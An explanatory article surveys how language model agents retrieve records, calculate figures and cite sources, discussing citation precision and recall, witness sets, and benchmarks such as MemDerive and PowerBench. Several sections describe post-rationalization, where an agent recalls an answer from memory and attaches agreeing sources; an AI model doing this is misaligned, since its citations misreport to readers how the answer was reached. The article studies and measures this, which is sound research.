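# Evidence citation and use in language model agents that retrieve data for calculations

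## What happens when an agent retrieves data, calculates and cites?

A language model agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools, such as a search engine, a file reader or a calculator. People ask such agents quantitative questions about large collections of records, such as how fast a company's revenue grew, how many shares an investment group held, or which of several power-grid devices drifted furthest from normal. The agent must find the right records, take figures from them, calculate, and cite its sources. Readers need the citations to check the answer, but an agent can get the correct number and still cite records that are incomplete, wrong, or irrelevant to how it got there.

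### From the question to the cited answer

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on company filings, runs every agent through four fixed stages: retrieve, extract, calculate and synthesize. Suppose the question is how much a company's revenue grew in 2025. The model first writes up to six search queries, and a keyword search returns the five best-matching passages for each. Next, the model quotes every line it intends to use and states the scale of each figure, since "460" in a table may mean 460 thousand or 460 million. The model then picks a formula, and the harness (the ordinary software around the model) evaluates it. The figures that enter the calculation are called operands. Last, the model writes a short report with citations.

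Many agents work more loosely than this. The harness in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) builds on ReAct, a pattern in which one model decides what to look up, calls a tool, reasons over the result and repeats. Its tools include a web search, a search of EDGAR (the public database of filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission), and a parser that saves a web page to a store outside the model's context. The context is the text the model can read when it writes the next step. Its length is limited, so the model can't use a saved page until another tool call retrieves the relevant part.

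The trace is the log of this whole process. It contains the queries, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and their results, the model's written steps, and the final answer. Zhu and colleagues use it to find the earliest stage whose output differs from the reference answer, so a developer can tell whether to check the search or the formula.

The log doesn't contain everything one would like to know, though. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing evidence through agents, sorts the links in a trace by where they come from. The harness emits some directly, for example that a given passage went into a given step. Annotators or other models infer others afterwards, for example that a passage supports a claim. The agent declares the rest, and these normally include citations, which are the agent's own statements about where a number came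 from. The survey rates such statements as the weakest kind of link. The model's written reasoning calls for the same caution, because it is also text that the model produced rather than an observation of the computation behind the answer.

### Five kinds of evidence behind one number

A hypothetical company has revenue of 400 million in 2024 and 460 million in 2025, so its revenue growth is (460 − 400) / 400, or 15%. Each year's annual report has a row with that year's revenue. Several pages after the revenue row, the 2025 report also lists an order backlog (orders placed but not yet delivered) of 460 million.

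The *needed* evidence is the set of records from which the answer can be derived, here the two revenue rows. Real filings often contain more than one such set, because a report tends to repeat last year's figure next to this year's. *MemDerive* (2026) calls a minimal set that suffices a "witness". The *retrieved* evidence is whatever the agent's searches returned, whether or not the agent opened it. The *available* evidence is the content that the agent read into the model's context.

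When an agent retrieves a page through search, the page's full text is often not available to the model. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that models given identical search results answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions from the snippets alone, without opening a page. The five systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) likewise cite mostly from search results. For two of those systems, both Anthropic models, the search results are encrypted, so an outside observer can't tell how much of each page the model saw.

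The *used* evidence is the content that influenced the answer, so changing it could change the answer. The *cited* evidence is what the agent names as its sources. Suppose four agents read both revenue rows and all answer 15%.

| What the agent does | Records it used | Records it cites | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites only the 2025 figure | Both revenue rows | 2025 revenue | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
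| Cites a different row that contains 460 | Both revenue rows | 2024 revenue, 2025 backlog | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Recalls the growth rate, then attaches the filings | Neither row | Both revenue rows | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cites exactly what it used | Both revenue rows | Both revenue rows | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Citation precision is the share of cited records that are needed, and citation recall is the share of needed records that the agent cites. A grader who looks only at the answer gives all four agents full marks.

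With only the 2025 figure cited, a reader opens the report, finds 460 exactly where the agent pointed, and still can't get to 15%. Nothing in the citation is false; half of the calculation just has no source. The backlog citation is worse, and easier to miss, because a program that searches the cited row for the number 460 will find it. (A variant of this mistake is possible too. The agent might really have taken its 460 from the backlog row. Then the citation is an honest account of what happened, and the answer is right only because two unrelated quantities happened to coincide that year.)

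The agent that recalled the growth rate and the agent that calculated it produce the same text, so a reader can't tell them apart from the answer and its citations. Changing the 2025 revenue in the file to 480 and running both again reveals the difference. The agent that calculated the rate now answers 20%, while the one that recalled it still answers 15%.

Recall did no harm in this answer, since the number is right and the filings support it. But the reader took the citation to mean that the answer depends on the data, when the agent had recalled it from memory. If the company later restates its revenue, an agent that works this way will keep reporting the old rate beside a link to the corrected filing.

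### Why a calculated figure is harder to cite than a quoted one

If someone asks for the capital of Germany, one sentence in one document contains the answer, and checking a citation means looking for that sentence. Calculated answers depart from this pattern in several ways.

An agent can calculate a correct answer that appears in none of its sources. Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PANINI-DR*, a research system with several cooperating agents. The question is how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. Rosalynn Carter was born on 18 August 1927 and the accords were signed on 17 September 1978, so she was 51. None of the three pages that the system opened contains that number, so a checker that looks for the answer's text in the saved sources gives no credit for a well-founded answer. Turali and colleagues added a second check that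 matches the two dates to the sources and repeats the calculation. With this check, the share of the system's answers counted as both correct and recoverable from evidence rose from 66.1% to 72.3% on FRAMES, the test that the question comes from. By contrast, HyMem, one of the systems they compared, answered 154 of the 824 FRAMES questions without retrieving anything.

A calculation also needs all of its records together. One task in *FinFIRST*, a set of 123 financial search tasks (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), asks for Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. The agent needs four quarterly figures from Meta, which sum to 85.278 billion dollars, and an industry report's total of 117.70 billion. The quotient is 72.45%. If any of the five figures is missing, the other four do not support even a weaker version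 of the answer. Some necessary records supply no figures for the calculation. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives agents simulated data from power-grid equipment. In some tasks, the agent must read a fault report to learn the operating conditions, because these determine which version of a rule applies to the hourly measurements. If the agent applies the wrong version, the result is worthless.

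Another problem is that the same digits can mean different things. A number's binding is what it refers to (its entity, concept, period, unit and scope). Zhu and colleagues asked how many shares of the games publisher Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 256, a number copied correctly from a holdings report, but that was the holding of one member firm. The group held 2,854,645 shares. For this reason, *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) gives one score for the number and another for whether the cited cells match the metric, company, period and sign that the question calls for.

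### Two meanings of "faithful"

Much of the literature discusses these problems under the heading of faithfulness, a word with two uses. In older work on text generation, an output is faithful if the supplied text supports it. In work on explanations, an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both definitions. The recalled growth rate with the right filings attached is faithful in the first sense, because the filings support it, but not in the second, because the model didn't get the rate from them. A high "faithfulness" score therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

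*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) proposed the terms citation correctness, for whether the cited document supports the statement, and citation faithfulness, for whether the model relied on the document to produce it. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to write from.) For example, a model asked for Germany's capital might answer "Berlin" and cite a document that says so. The citation is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from the document. If the model already knew the answer and looked for a document that agreed, the output would be identical. The paper calls this post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes it as writing the answer first and then attaching whatever passage looks close enough. Several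 groups have built experiments to expose it.

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful only if it points to a retrieved document that supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, so a citation must be correct to be faithful. For calculations, it seems more useful to let the two properties vary independently. If an agent mistakenly takes 460 from the backlog row and cites that row, the cited source shaped the answer but doesn't support it, and a description of the error should include both facts. From here on, a citation is correct if the source supports the answer, whatever the model relied on, and faithful if the source contributed to the answer, whether or not it should have.

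### From scoring answers to tracing steps

Early tests scored the final number. For *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), eleven finance professionals wrote 8,281 questions about pages from company earnings reports, each with a short program of arithmetic steps that leads to the answer. More than half of the questions need two or more facts. Chen and colleagues saw that a model sometimes reaches the correct answer by chance, so they also scored whether its program was mathematically equivalent to the expert's. (In the growth example, half-year revenues of 200 and 230 would also give 15%.) This second score can mark a correct program as wrong, because a question can have several correct programs. The report page came with each question, so the model had to pick facts from the page but didn't have to find the filing or tell a reader where the figures came from.

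*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, an automatic test of citations built on three sets of general-knowledge questions. The model under test cites passages for each statement, and a second model judges whether passages imply the statement. A statement counts toward citation recall if its cited passages together imply it. A citation counts against precision if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations still support the statement without it. ALCE's recall and precision differ from those in the table above because ALCE has no list of needed records and checks support statement by statement.

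One comparison in ALCE is directly relevant to the agent that answers from memory. On one question set, ChatGPT recovered 40.4% of the expected short answers when given five retrieved passages, with a citation recall of 73.6%. Without passages, it recovered 38.3%, but citation recall was only 26.7% when software then attached the best-matching passage to each statement. Citing after answering lowered the citation score only because the attached passages so often failed to support the text. ALCE's scoring does not penalize an answer from memory when the attached source happens to be the right one, as with the recalled 15%. Its questions also don't ask for calculations.

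This kind of scoring misses even more when an agent produces the answer. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues point out that ALCE and its successors connect a finished answer to its sources but cover little of the tool calls, saved notes and intermediate decisions in between. Suppose the agent in the growth example chose the revenue row because of a note from an earlier session about which line this user counts as revenue. The note affected the answer as much as either filing did, but no citation at the end of the sentence would show it. If the note were wrong, both citations would still lead to real rows containing the stated figures.

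The survey therefore gives separate labels to three relations that a citation doesn't distinguish: the harness supplied a record to a step, the step depended on that record, and the record's content supports the claim. The survey calls the first relation "use", which corresponds to available evidence above. Its "depend-on" is closer to what the growth example calls used evidence. These relations don't always occur together. For example, a tool's output can change an agent's decision without justifying anything. For a calculation, the natural unit to cite is smaller than the answer. The 2024 row supports the operand 400, the 2025 row supports the operand 460, and a formula connects the two operands to 15%. A citation attached to the final percentage doesn't show these connections, so a reader has to reconstruct them to find out whether a piece is missing.

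More detailed logs alone would not solve this. The survey argues that no level of logging can show whether a step depended on a record, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the record. It advises people who build auditable agents to log at the level of steps and use the rest of the budget for the ability to replay a step with a record removed and for a fixed procedure for judging support. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets it catalogs tests the whole chain from source to answer.

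## What evidence does a calculated answer need?

To call a citation incomplete, a grader needs a list of what it should have contained. Writing that list by hand is easy for a growth rate with two revenue rows. It becomes unreliable when an answer depends on dozens of records, especially if some are out of date and others matter only because of what they rule out. *MemDerive*, which appeared in October 2026 as a test of memory for long-running agents, computes the lists instead. Each of its histories starts as a set of formal facts and rules. A program derives every answer from these and keeps track of what it used, and only then does software turn the facts into the ordinary sentences that an agent reads. (PowerBench's "evidence atoms" and the "evidence contracts" of FinRCA-Bench, another test of agents, likewise fix in advance what each answer needs.)

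### Vera's business trips

A small example from the benchmark has eleven records. The question, asked in August, is how many of Vera's business trips in 2026 go outside her home country. All the places are fictional.

| Record | Month | Content | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January | Ashfell is a city in Corvia | Yes |
| 2 | January | Corby is a city in Corvia | Yes |
| 3 | January | Lunmar is in Meleth | Yes |
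| 4 | January | Halewick is in Drossel | Yes |
| 5 | January | Vera's base is Ashfell | Yes |
| 6 | February | Hotel in Lunmar for trip Anser | Yes |
| 7 | March | Hotel in Halewick for trip Grus | No, record 10 replaces it |
| 8 | April | Hotel in Halewick for trip Ibex | Yes |
| 9 | June | List of Vera's 2026 trips: Anser, Grus, Ibex and no others | Yes |
| 10 | July | Grus no longer goes to Halewick; hotel in Corby instead | Yes |
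| 11 | August | Chat remark that Vera is abroad more than at her desk | No |

Vera's home is in Corvia (records 5 and 1). Anser goes to Lunmar (record 6), which is in Meleth (record 3), and Ibex goes to Halewick (record 8), which is in Drossel (record 4), so both trips are abroad. Grus was also going to Halewick, but record 10 changed its destination to Corby, which is in Corvia (record 2). That leaves two trips abroad.

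The derivation graph is a diagram of these steps, with the answer at the top and the records at the bottom. The intermediate states between them, such as the country of each trip, are not in any record but follow from several of them. Each arrow runs from a result to an input it needs. The same input can serve several results, as Vera's home country does here for all three trips.

*MemDerive* defines two sets of records from this graph. The support contains every record that contributes to some derivation of the answer. A witness is a minimal part of the support that is still enough to derive the answer, so removing any record from it breaks the derivation. Vera's question has only one witness, which is the same as the support and contains nine of the eleven records.

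The answer "two" needs nine records, as we can see by splitting it into a lower and an upper limit. Seven records show that Vera makes *at least* two trips abroad: 1 and 5 for her home, 3 and 6 for Anser, 4 and 8 for Ibex, and 9, the only one that connects the trips with Vera. Five show that she makes *at most* two: 9 again, which limits her to three trips, and 1, 2, 5 and 10, which show that Grus stays in Corvia. Records 1, 5 and 9 count towards both limits, so the total is nine.

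An agent that finds the March booking for Grus but misses the July change will place Grus in Drossel and count three trips. Its citations will be genuine and about the right trip but out of date, which is an error of binding. The mistake is easy to make because record 10 is about a hotel and mentions neither Vera nor foreign travel, while the record that contains the word "abroad" is the chat remark, which doesn't settle the question.

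Record 9 adds no trip to those in the bookings, but its words "no other trips" establish that the list is complete. Before it arrives in June, the history contains three bookings, all in foreign cities, but the correct answer is "unknown" rather than three because nothing rules out a fourth trip. The calculation of Meta's advertising share in the previous section didn't need such a record because everyone knows that a year has four quarters, whereas the number of trips Vera takes isn't known in advance.

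### Where the idea of a witness comes from

The definition comes from database research, where a user may want to know why a row appears in a query result. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of answer. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the row appears, and where-provenance is the location a value came from.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference with a travel portal. One table lists agencies with their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. BayTours is in the result because it runs boat tours to Santa Cruz and Monterey. Either tour would be enough, so its result row has two minimal witnesses: the agency's row with the Santa Cruz tour row, and the agency's row with the Monterey tour row.

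The name and the phone number both come from the agency's row, so where-provenance leads only to that row. A reader who checks the row will find the whole result there but still can't tell whether BayTours has a boat. Where-provenance is even less useful for a calculated figure, because only the figure's operands appear in the sources.

Cheney and colleagues also note that two queries that always return the same result have the same minimal witnesses, even when they draw on different records. At least for simple queries, then, the needed records depend only on the question and the data, so a grader doesn't need to know which of several correct programs an agent ran.

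Vera's question is less simple because a new record in her history can change the count, as record 10 did, whereas adding a row to the travel portal can never remove BayTours from the result. The nine records therefore give the answer "two" only if no later record revises them, and none of the nine shows that there is no such record. A reader who checks all nine and repeats the calculation must still trust that the agent's search would have found a later change, such as a cancellation of the Lunmar hotel last week.

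### Scoring a citation

*MemDerive* calculates citation precision and recall from these sets. Let C be the set of records the agent cites, S the support, and W any one witness. Vertical bars stand for the number of records in a set, and ∩ for the records two sets share.

- Precision = |C ∩ S| / |C|
- Recall = the highest value of |C ∩ W| / |W| over all witnesses W

Suppose an agent answers "two" and cites records 6, 8, 10 and 11. Many people would probably accept this, since those records are the current booking for each trip and a remark about Vera's travels. Three of the four cited records are needed, so precision is 75%. But the answer needs nine records in total, so recall is only 33%. The missing records give Vera's base, the countries of all four cities, and the list of trips.

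The benchmark also reports "witnessed accuracy", which counts a correct answer only if precision and recall both reach 50%. The agent above fails and would need to cite two more of the missing records to pass. This threshold is lenient, since the agent in the growth example that cited only the 2025 revenue would pass with a recall of exactly 50%. Recall is a useful measure of how much searching the reader has left to do, but the reader can rederive a calculated answer only when recall is 100%.

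### Several sets of records can suffice

If the 2025 report in the growth example repeats the 2024 revenue, there are two witnesses, each consisting of the 2025 figure and one copy of the 2024 figure, and the support contains all three. An agent can cite either pair and get full precision and recall. If recall were instead the share of the whole support, a sufficient pair would score only two thirds. An agent that cites both copies of the 2024 figure but omits the 2025 figure still gets full precision, but its recall is 50%. The drawback of this scoring is that *MemDerive* doesn't penalize redundant citations, so an agent could overwhelm its reader with copies of the same number.

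Human annotators usually record a single set of evidence. *HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three simulated personal computers with more than 2,000 files in total. For each of 581 questions, annotators recorded the smallest set of files sufficient to derive the answer. They also marked the relevant page, table row or time in a recording, and linked the steps of a reference solution to these locations. However, the main retrieval score compares whole files, so an agent that opens the right report but reads the wrong page still gets credit for the file.

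Using a single reference set is a limitation. When choosing whose files to use, Yang and colleagues required at least two independent files to support each key personal fact. This makes the facts auditable, but it also means many questions probably have a second valid set of files, and an agent that finds the second set loses points.

On this benchmark, an agent built on GPT-5.2 answered 48.2% of the factual questions correctly, but its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for retrieving the needed files was only 24.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent often answered correctly without the needed files, and suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training. That may explain part of the gap, because some of the files derive from public legal and financial documents. But an agent that opens the one needed file and six others has read everything it needed, and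 its F1 is still only 25%, because its recall is 100% and its precision is one seventh. A low F1 with high accuracy can mean that the agent answered from memory, used a different valid set of files, or opened many files it didn't need.

The opposite pattern is easier to interpret. A ReAct agent built on the open model Qwen3 had a higher F1 (43.1%) but answered only 28.5% of the questions correctly, so finding relevant files was not enough to get the answers right.

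### Rules, definitions and common knowledge

Vera's answer also depends on rules. A trip's country is the country of the city where the traveler has a booking, a person's home country is the country of the city where they are based, and a trip is foreign if the two differ. None of these rules is in the witness, because the benchmark treats them as a fixed part of the domain. But *MemDerive* treats a rule declared in a record like any other evidence. Suppose the travel office gets a memo in May to count Meleth as domestic. The answer drops to one, and the memo becomes the tenth record in the witness. If a July memo revokes it, the answer returns to two.

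Declared rules matter in many of the benchmark's 1,503 questions, including 153 that involve a changed rule, 138 that involve an exception to a rule, and 8 that need a conversion. A rule seems to need a citation when another version of it could plausibly apply and would change the answer. An exchange rate needs a source and a date, because a different day's rate gives a different result. A company's own definition of "adjusted" profit also needs a source, but the formula for a percentage does not.

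The evidence an answer needs depends partly on what the reader can be expected to know. *MemDerive* invents its places, people and currencies so that a model has to take every fact from the history. If Vera had traveled between well-known cities, few readers would ask for proof of which country each is in, and the answer would need only five records (her base, three bookings and the list of trips) instead of nine. Citing the three bookings would then give a recall of 60% instead of 33%. A benchmark therefore needs a set rule for what counts as common knowledge.

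### Evidence that something is absent

*MemDerive* distinguishes a justified zero, where the history establishes that the number is zero or the set is empty, from an unknown, where the history doesn't establish the answer. The benchmark has 137 questions whose answer is a justified zero and 190 whose answer is unknown. A travel record for 2027 that contains no trips and is marked complete justifies a zero, and the agent can cite it. If there is no travel record at all, the answer is unknown. The derivation graph then has a marker for the missing fact instead of a record, so the agent has nothing to cite there.

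The benchmark's formulas count only records, so they don't cover whether an agent should cite a search that found nothing. Such a search may have missed evidence that exists. One question in *HippoCamp* asks what the user usually does each week for their health. The evidence was spread over calendar entries, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails, but a simple retrieval system returned financial reports, including Walmart's annual report for 2017, and concluded that no relevant evidence existed. If it had cited this search as its source, the retrieval failure would have looked like a fact about the user.

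The kind of search also matters. An exact database query that checks every row of a table can establish that the table has no fourth trip for Vera, but a keyword search that returns the five best matches can't, however poor those matches are. Neither search shows that the table contains every trip, so a record like number 9 is still necessary.

It seems best for an agent to report a search that found nothing (what it looked for, where and when) separately from its sources. "I found no other trips in the travel database" is useful, and a reader can check it by searching again, but the stronger claim "There were no other trips" needs a record showing that the list is complete.

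### Correct answers with incomplete citations

An agent can have all the evidence it needs, answer correctly, and still cite only part of that evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, call this citation failure and distinguish it from response failure, where the answer is wrong and no citation could support it. In one of their examples, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document omits the evidence that Kinshasa is the capital.

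Buchmann and Gurevych gave models questions with about twenty documents each, knowing which documents were needed, and measured citation recall on the questions answered correctly. When one document was sufficient, models with at least 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) cited it almost every time. On two sets of questions that mostly need several documents, Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the original experiments, had a recall of only about 74% and 75%. A later version of the study added GPT models and found lower recall on these sets for every model.

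Most of this comes from models citing the wrong documents or too few. In chains of reasoning, recall was highest for the document containing the answer and fell sharply for the documents behind earlier steps. For Vera, the equivalent would be citing the bookings but not the records of where the cities are.

Some of the questions ask how much time passed between two events, so the answer appears in neither document. Most models cited the evidence for these more completely than for two-step questions whose answer appears word for word in one document. Buchmann and Gurevych suspect that a literal match draws a model toward that document at the expense of the others. Calculated answers usually have no such match, so the result is encouraging for calculations. But a time span needs only two dates, and the advantage may not hold when an answer needs nine or forty records.

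Models also tended to cite more completely where they answered more questions correctly (the correlation across models and datasets was 0.745). However, Qwen3-1.7B answered slightly more of the multi-step questions correctly than the larger Qwen3-4B, 15.6% against 14.3%, but cited less completely. On the questions each model got right, citation recall was 45% for Qwen3-1.7B and 59% for Qwen3-4B.

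Their remedy, Citention, scores each document by combining three signals: the probability the model gave the citation when writing it, how strongly the document matches in a conventional search, and how much attention the model's internal layers gave the document. It then cites the highest-scoring documents. This combination had the best average citation score on each of six open models, and it improved on the model's own citations in all but one pairing of model and dataset. Attention helped most for the document that contains the answer, and search helped most for earlier steps.

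The method only works with access to a model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide. The researchers also set in advance how many documents it cites for each dataset or question, whereas an agent counting Vera's trips doesn't know beforehand that it needs nine records. Setting this number removes much of the difficulty, since citing too few documents is one of the main errors.

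### Finding all of the records

In most practical settings, the agent has to gather the records itself. *MemDerive* measures this on ten histories about travel reimbursement, shopping and degree planning, with 4,692 records in total. Half of the questions have a witness of three records or fewer, but the largest witness has 69, and the full version of Vera's question needs 44.

The benchmark compares four memory systems (Mem0, Cognee, LightMem and MemoryOS) with BM25, a decades-old method that ranks texts by the words they share with a question. The memory systems process a history as it arrives and later supply the parts that seem relevant to the question. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning mode off, wrote all the answers.

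| What the answer model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text from one of the four memory systems | 30–48% |
| Text from keyword search (BM25) | 58% |
| The whole history | 80% |
| Only the supporting records | 96% |

So the model could nearly always work out the answer when it had the right records. The memory systems answered 73–93% of questions with a single supporting record, but only 15–27% of those with ten or more.

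Keyword search's lead depends partly on how much text each system passes to the model. In a separate comparison on 400 questions, Mem0 reached 77% when it could supply 8,000 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word), and the best version of keyword search reached 79% with 16,000. When the model was given the whole history, switching on its reasoning mode raised its score from 80% to 93%, so much of the harm from irrelevant records was avoidable. An agent that can search again also has an easier task than these systems, which retrieve once and then answer.

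On citation precision and recall, the systems ranked in the same order as on accuracy. Outdated records were a particular problem. Among the questions whose evidence lay furthest back in the history, 20% of Mem0's answers cited a record that a later one had replaced. (Mem0 doesn't return the identity of the original records, so the benchmark reconstructs its citations from stored links. Some of these errors may therefore come from the way Mem0 stores its memories rather than from the model's choice of sources.)

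To find out why answers were wrong, the benchmark tests each system with direct questions about the intermediate states. Suppose a system wrongly answers that Vera makes three trips abroad. When asked which country Corby is in, it may still correctly answer Corvia. The system had this fact but didn't retrieve it for the question about trips. *MemDerive* calls such a state "ungathered". Of the memory systems' wrong answers, 61–85% involved at least one ungathered state. Mem0, Cognee and keyword search correctly answered 86–94% of direct questions about results one step above the records. When the model had only the text retrieved for the larger question, it correctly answered 54–74% of the same questions.

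However, 56–83% of the memory systems' wrong answers also involved a fact or rule that the system couldn't return even when asked for it, though a wrong answer can have several causes. Rules were the bigger problem. Mem0 returned 90% of facts on request but only 17% of rules, and LightMem returned 56% of facts and 8% of rules. For example, if a system stores "Vera booked a hotel in Lunmar" but drops the memo about which countries count as domestic, it has lost needed evidence before anyone asks a question.

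The researchers then rebuilt the wrong answers from each system's own replies to the direct questions. This corrected between a third and a half of them for Mem0, Cognee and MemoryOS, but only 9% for LightMem, which had lost too many facts. Overall accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points. However, the benchmark supplied the direct questions from a derivation graph it already had. An agent has to work out for itself that answering a question about trips abroad means asking where Corby is.

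## Does an agent fail because it lacks the evidence or because it reasons badly?

A wrong answer alone isn't enough to identify why an agent failed. The agent may never have found the right record, found it but not opened it, opened it and miscalculated, or calculated correctly but written the result in a form that the grading software couldn't read. Whoever has to fix the agent needs to know which of these happened, because better search won't correct an arithmetic error, and even a stronger model can't calculate from a file it hasn't opened.

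On *MemDerive*, the main obstacle was access to evidence. Three other recent benchmarks (PowerBench, FinRCA-Bench and DataTrace) also compare the records an agent or its search retrieved with a hidden list of the records needed. Their results are mixed.

### Comparing a trace with a hidden list

PowerBench has 300 questions about 761 simulated power-grid devices, with 13 million hourly readings and about 25,000 reports. Wang and colleagues give every agent the same five tools, which list files, search them, read documents, read ranges of measurements and run Python. An agent has 50 tool calls and 300 seconds per question. After that, the harness switches off the tools and prompts the agent for a final answer based on what it has gathered.

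Each question comes with a set of "evidence atoms" that the agent never sees. An atom is one fact that the solution needs, together with all the places in the files where the benchmark accepts it, such as a row in a report or a range of hours in a table of measurements. Two measures compare the trace with this set:

- Retrieval recall = atoms with an accepted source among the search results or file listings / all atoms for the question
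- Reading recall = atoms whose content entered the model's context / all atoms for the question

Reading recall can exceed retrieval recall because an agent can open a file that no search returned. For example, it might work out the name of a device's measurement file from the names of other files and read that file directly. On questions about several devices, GPT-5.6-Sol had a retrieval recall of 57% and a reading recall of 81%. Subtracting one measure from the other therefore doesn't give the share of evidence that an agent found but left unread. Retrieval recall is also more lenient, because it only requires the right file to appear in the search results, while reading recall requires the agent to read the right part of it.

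One question concerns a stability-control device with hardware version 2.0 in the "Fufeng DC project". The agent must open the inspection report that starts on 1 March 2024 and find the metric that was furthest from normal when the inspection ended. The distance from normal is |v − μ| / σ, where v is the reading, μ is the metric's normal mean and σ is its normal standard deviation. The agent then analyzes the next 72 hourly readings of that metric. The correct metric is memory utilization, which was 0.9276 standard deviations from its normal mean. Over the 72 hours it averaged 39.3423% and peaked at 49.1706%, first reaching that peak at 5:00 on 3 March.

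An agent can fail here in several ways. A careless search can lead it to the wrong device, because others match part of the description, and its answer will then be precise but irrelevant. It may find the right device but not read the catalog of normal values, which it needs to calculate deviations. Even with all the evidence, it must calculate the deviation of every metric, because all of them were less than one standard deviation from normal and none stands out in the report.

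The 72 hours also exclude the hour in which the inspection ended. An agent that starts one hour too early swaps one reading for another, and if the two differ by 0.01 percentage points, the average changes by 0.00014, which is more than the usual tolerance of 0.0001. Finally, the agent must return six fields in a fixed format, and an answer with any wrong field doesn't count as fully correct.

### Where PowerBench's agents lose the answer

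The benchmark has 60 such questions about how a device changes over time, 90 about whether a rule would trigger under the conditions described in a fault report, and 150 that involve comparing three to five devices. The overall score averages the share of fully correct answers across the three groups. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest score, 74.2%, followed by GLM-5.3 with 63.3%. The table shows some of the more informative results.

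| Model | Questions | Retrieval recall | Reading recall | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Rules | 91% | 41% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | Rules | 82% | 73% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Change over time | 97% | 96% | 50% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | Change over time | 93% | 96% | 87% |
| Kimi-K3 | Several devices | 69% | 68% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Several devices | 57% | 81% | 49% |

Qwen3.8-Max found nearly all of the sources for the rule questions but read less than half of the evidence. The trace shows that the immediate cause was failed tool calls, since 81% of its calls on these questions returned an error. Wang and colleagues caution that such errors can come from the model's own mistakes or from the software connecting it to the tools, so the result describes the whole system rather than the model alone.

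DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Doubao-Seed-Evolving are a cleaner comparison. They read the same share of the evidence on the questions about change over time, but Doubao-Seed-Evolving got 87% fully right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 50%. Most of that difference must arise after reading. Bad reasoning doesn't explain all of it, though, because 30 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 60 answers failed and 10 of those didn't fit the required format.

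The paper bases its main argument about reasoning on Kimi-K3's results. On the questions about several devices, this model read 68% of the evidence, 97% of its tool calls succeeded, and 99% of its answers had a valid format, but only four of its 150 answers were fully correct. Wang and colleagues conclude that models with "abundant evidence" and reliable tool use are limited by how well they calculate results for each device, compare them across devices and aggregate them into a final answer.

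### Is reasoning really the bottleneck?

Kimi-K3's average reading recall of 68% doesn't show that it had complete evidence for even one question. For example, an agent that reads everything about two of three devices and nothing about the third has a recall of about 67%. Even if it calculates perfectly, it can't tell which of the three devices deviated most, so it never gets a fully correct answer.

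Kimi-K3 got 30% of individual fields right, which is some sign of a problem beyond missing evidence. If it had complete evidence for two thirds of the devices, it should have been able to fill in more fields than that. But if it lacked some measurements for nearly every device, it couldn't have. The published averages are consistent with both possibilities.

An agent can also fail because it runs out of time. Wang and colleagues report how often four of the nine models hit the 300-second limit on these questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.6-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max hit it on 60–98% of them, depending on the model and the number of devices. GPT-5.6-Sol hit it on 4% of questions with three devices and 48% of those with five, while its share of fully correct answers fell from 60% to 40%. Wang and colleagues give no such figures for Kimi-K3 or GLM-5.3. They name DeepSeek-V4-Pro as another model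 that fails at reasoning across devices, but it ran out of time on at least 86% of the questions in every group, so it may have been reasoning well when it was stopped.

A side experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5.6-Sol answered the same 60 multi-device questions with different numbers of devices in the searchable files. With 200 devices, it hit the time limit on 42% of the questions and got 32% fully right. With all 761, it hit the limit on 22% and got 50% right, although its reading recall was nearly the same (81% and 84%). More devices should if anything make the task harder, so the extra time probably helped. (The runs with 761 devices came from an earlier batch, possibly with a slightly different version of the model, so that could also be part of the reason.)

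An agent that hasn't read every listed atom may still have the evidence it needs. On the rule questions, GLM-5.3 got 87 of 90 fully right with a reading recall of 73%. Three wrong answers can account for only a small part of the missing 27%, so the model must have answered many questions correctly without some of the atoms. One possible reason is that the fault reports in this dataset restate the rule and its thresholds, so an agent may not always need to open the separate rule file.

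A direct test would give each model all of the atoms for a question and check whether it can then answer. Wang and colleagues report no such test. The model that read the most evidence on the multi-device questions, GPT-5.6-Sol, also answered the most of them correctly, as one would expect if missing evidence were a large part of the problem. The comparison on change over time shows that models do fail after reading, but the paper does not provide enough support for the claim that such failures are the main obstacle when there are several devices.

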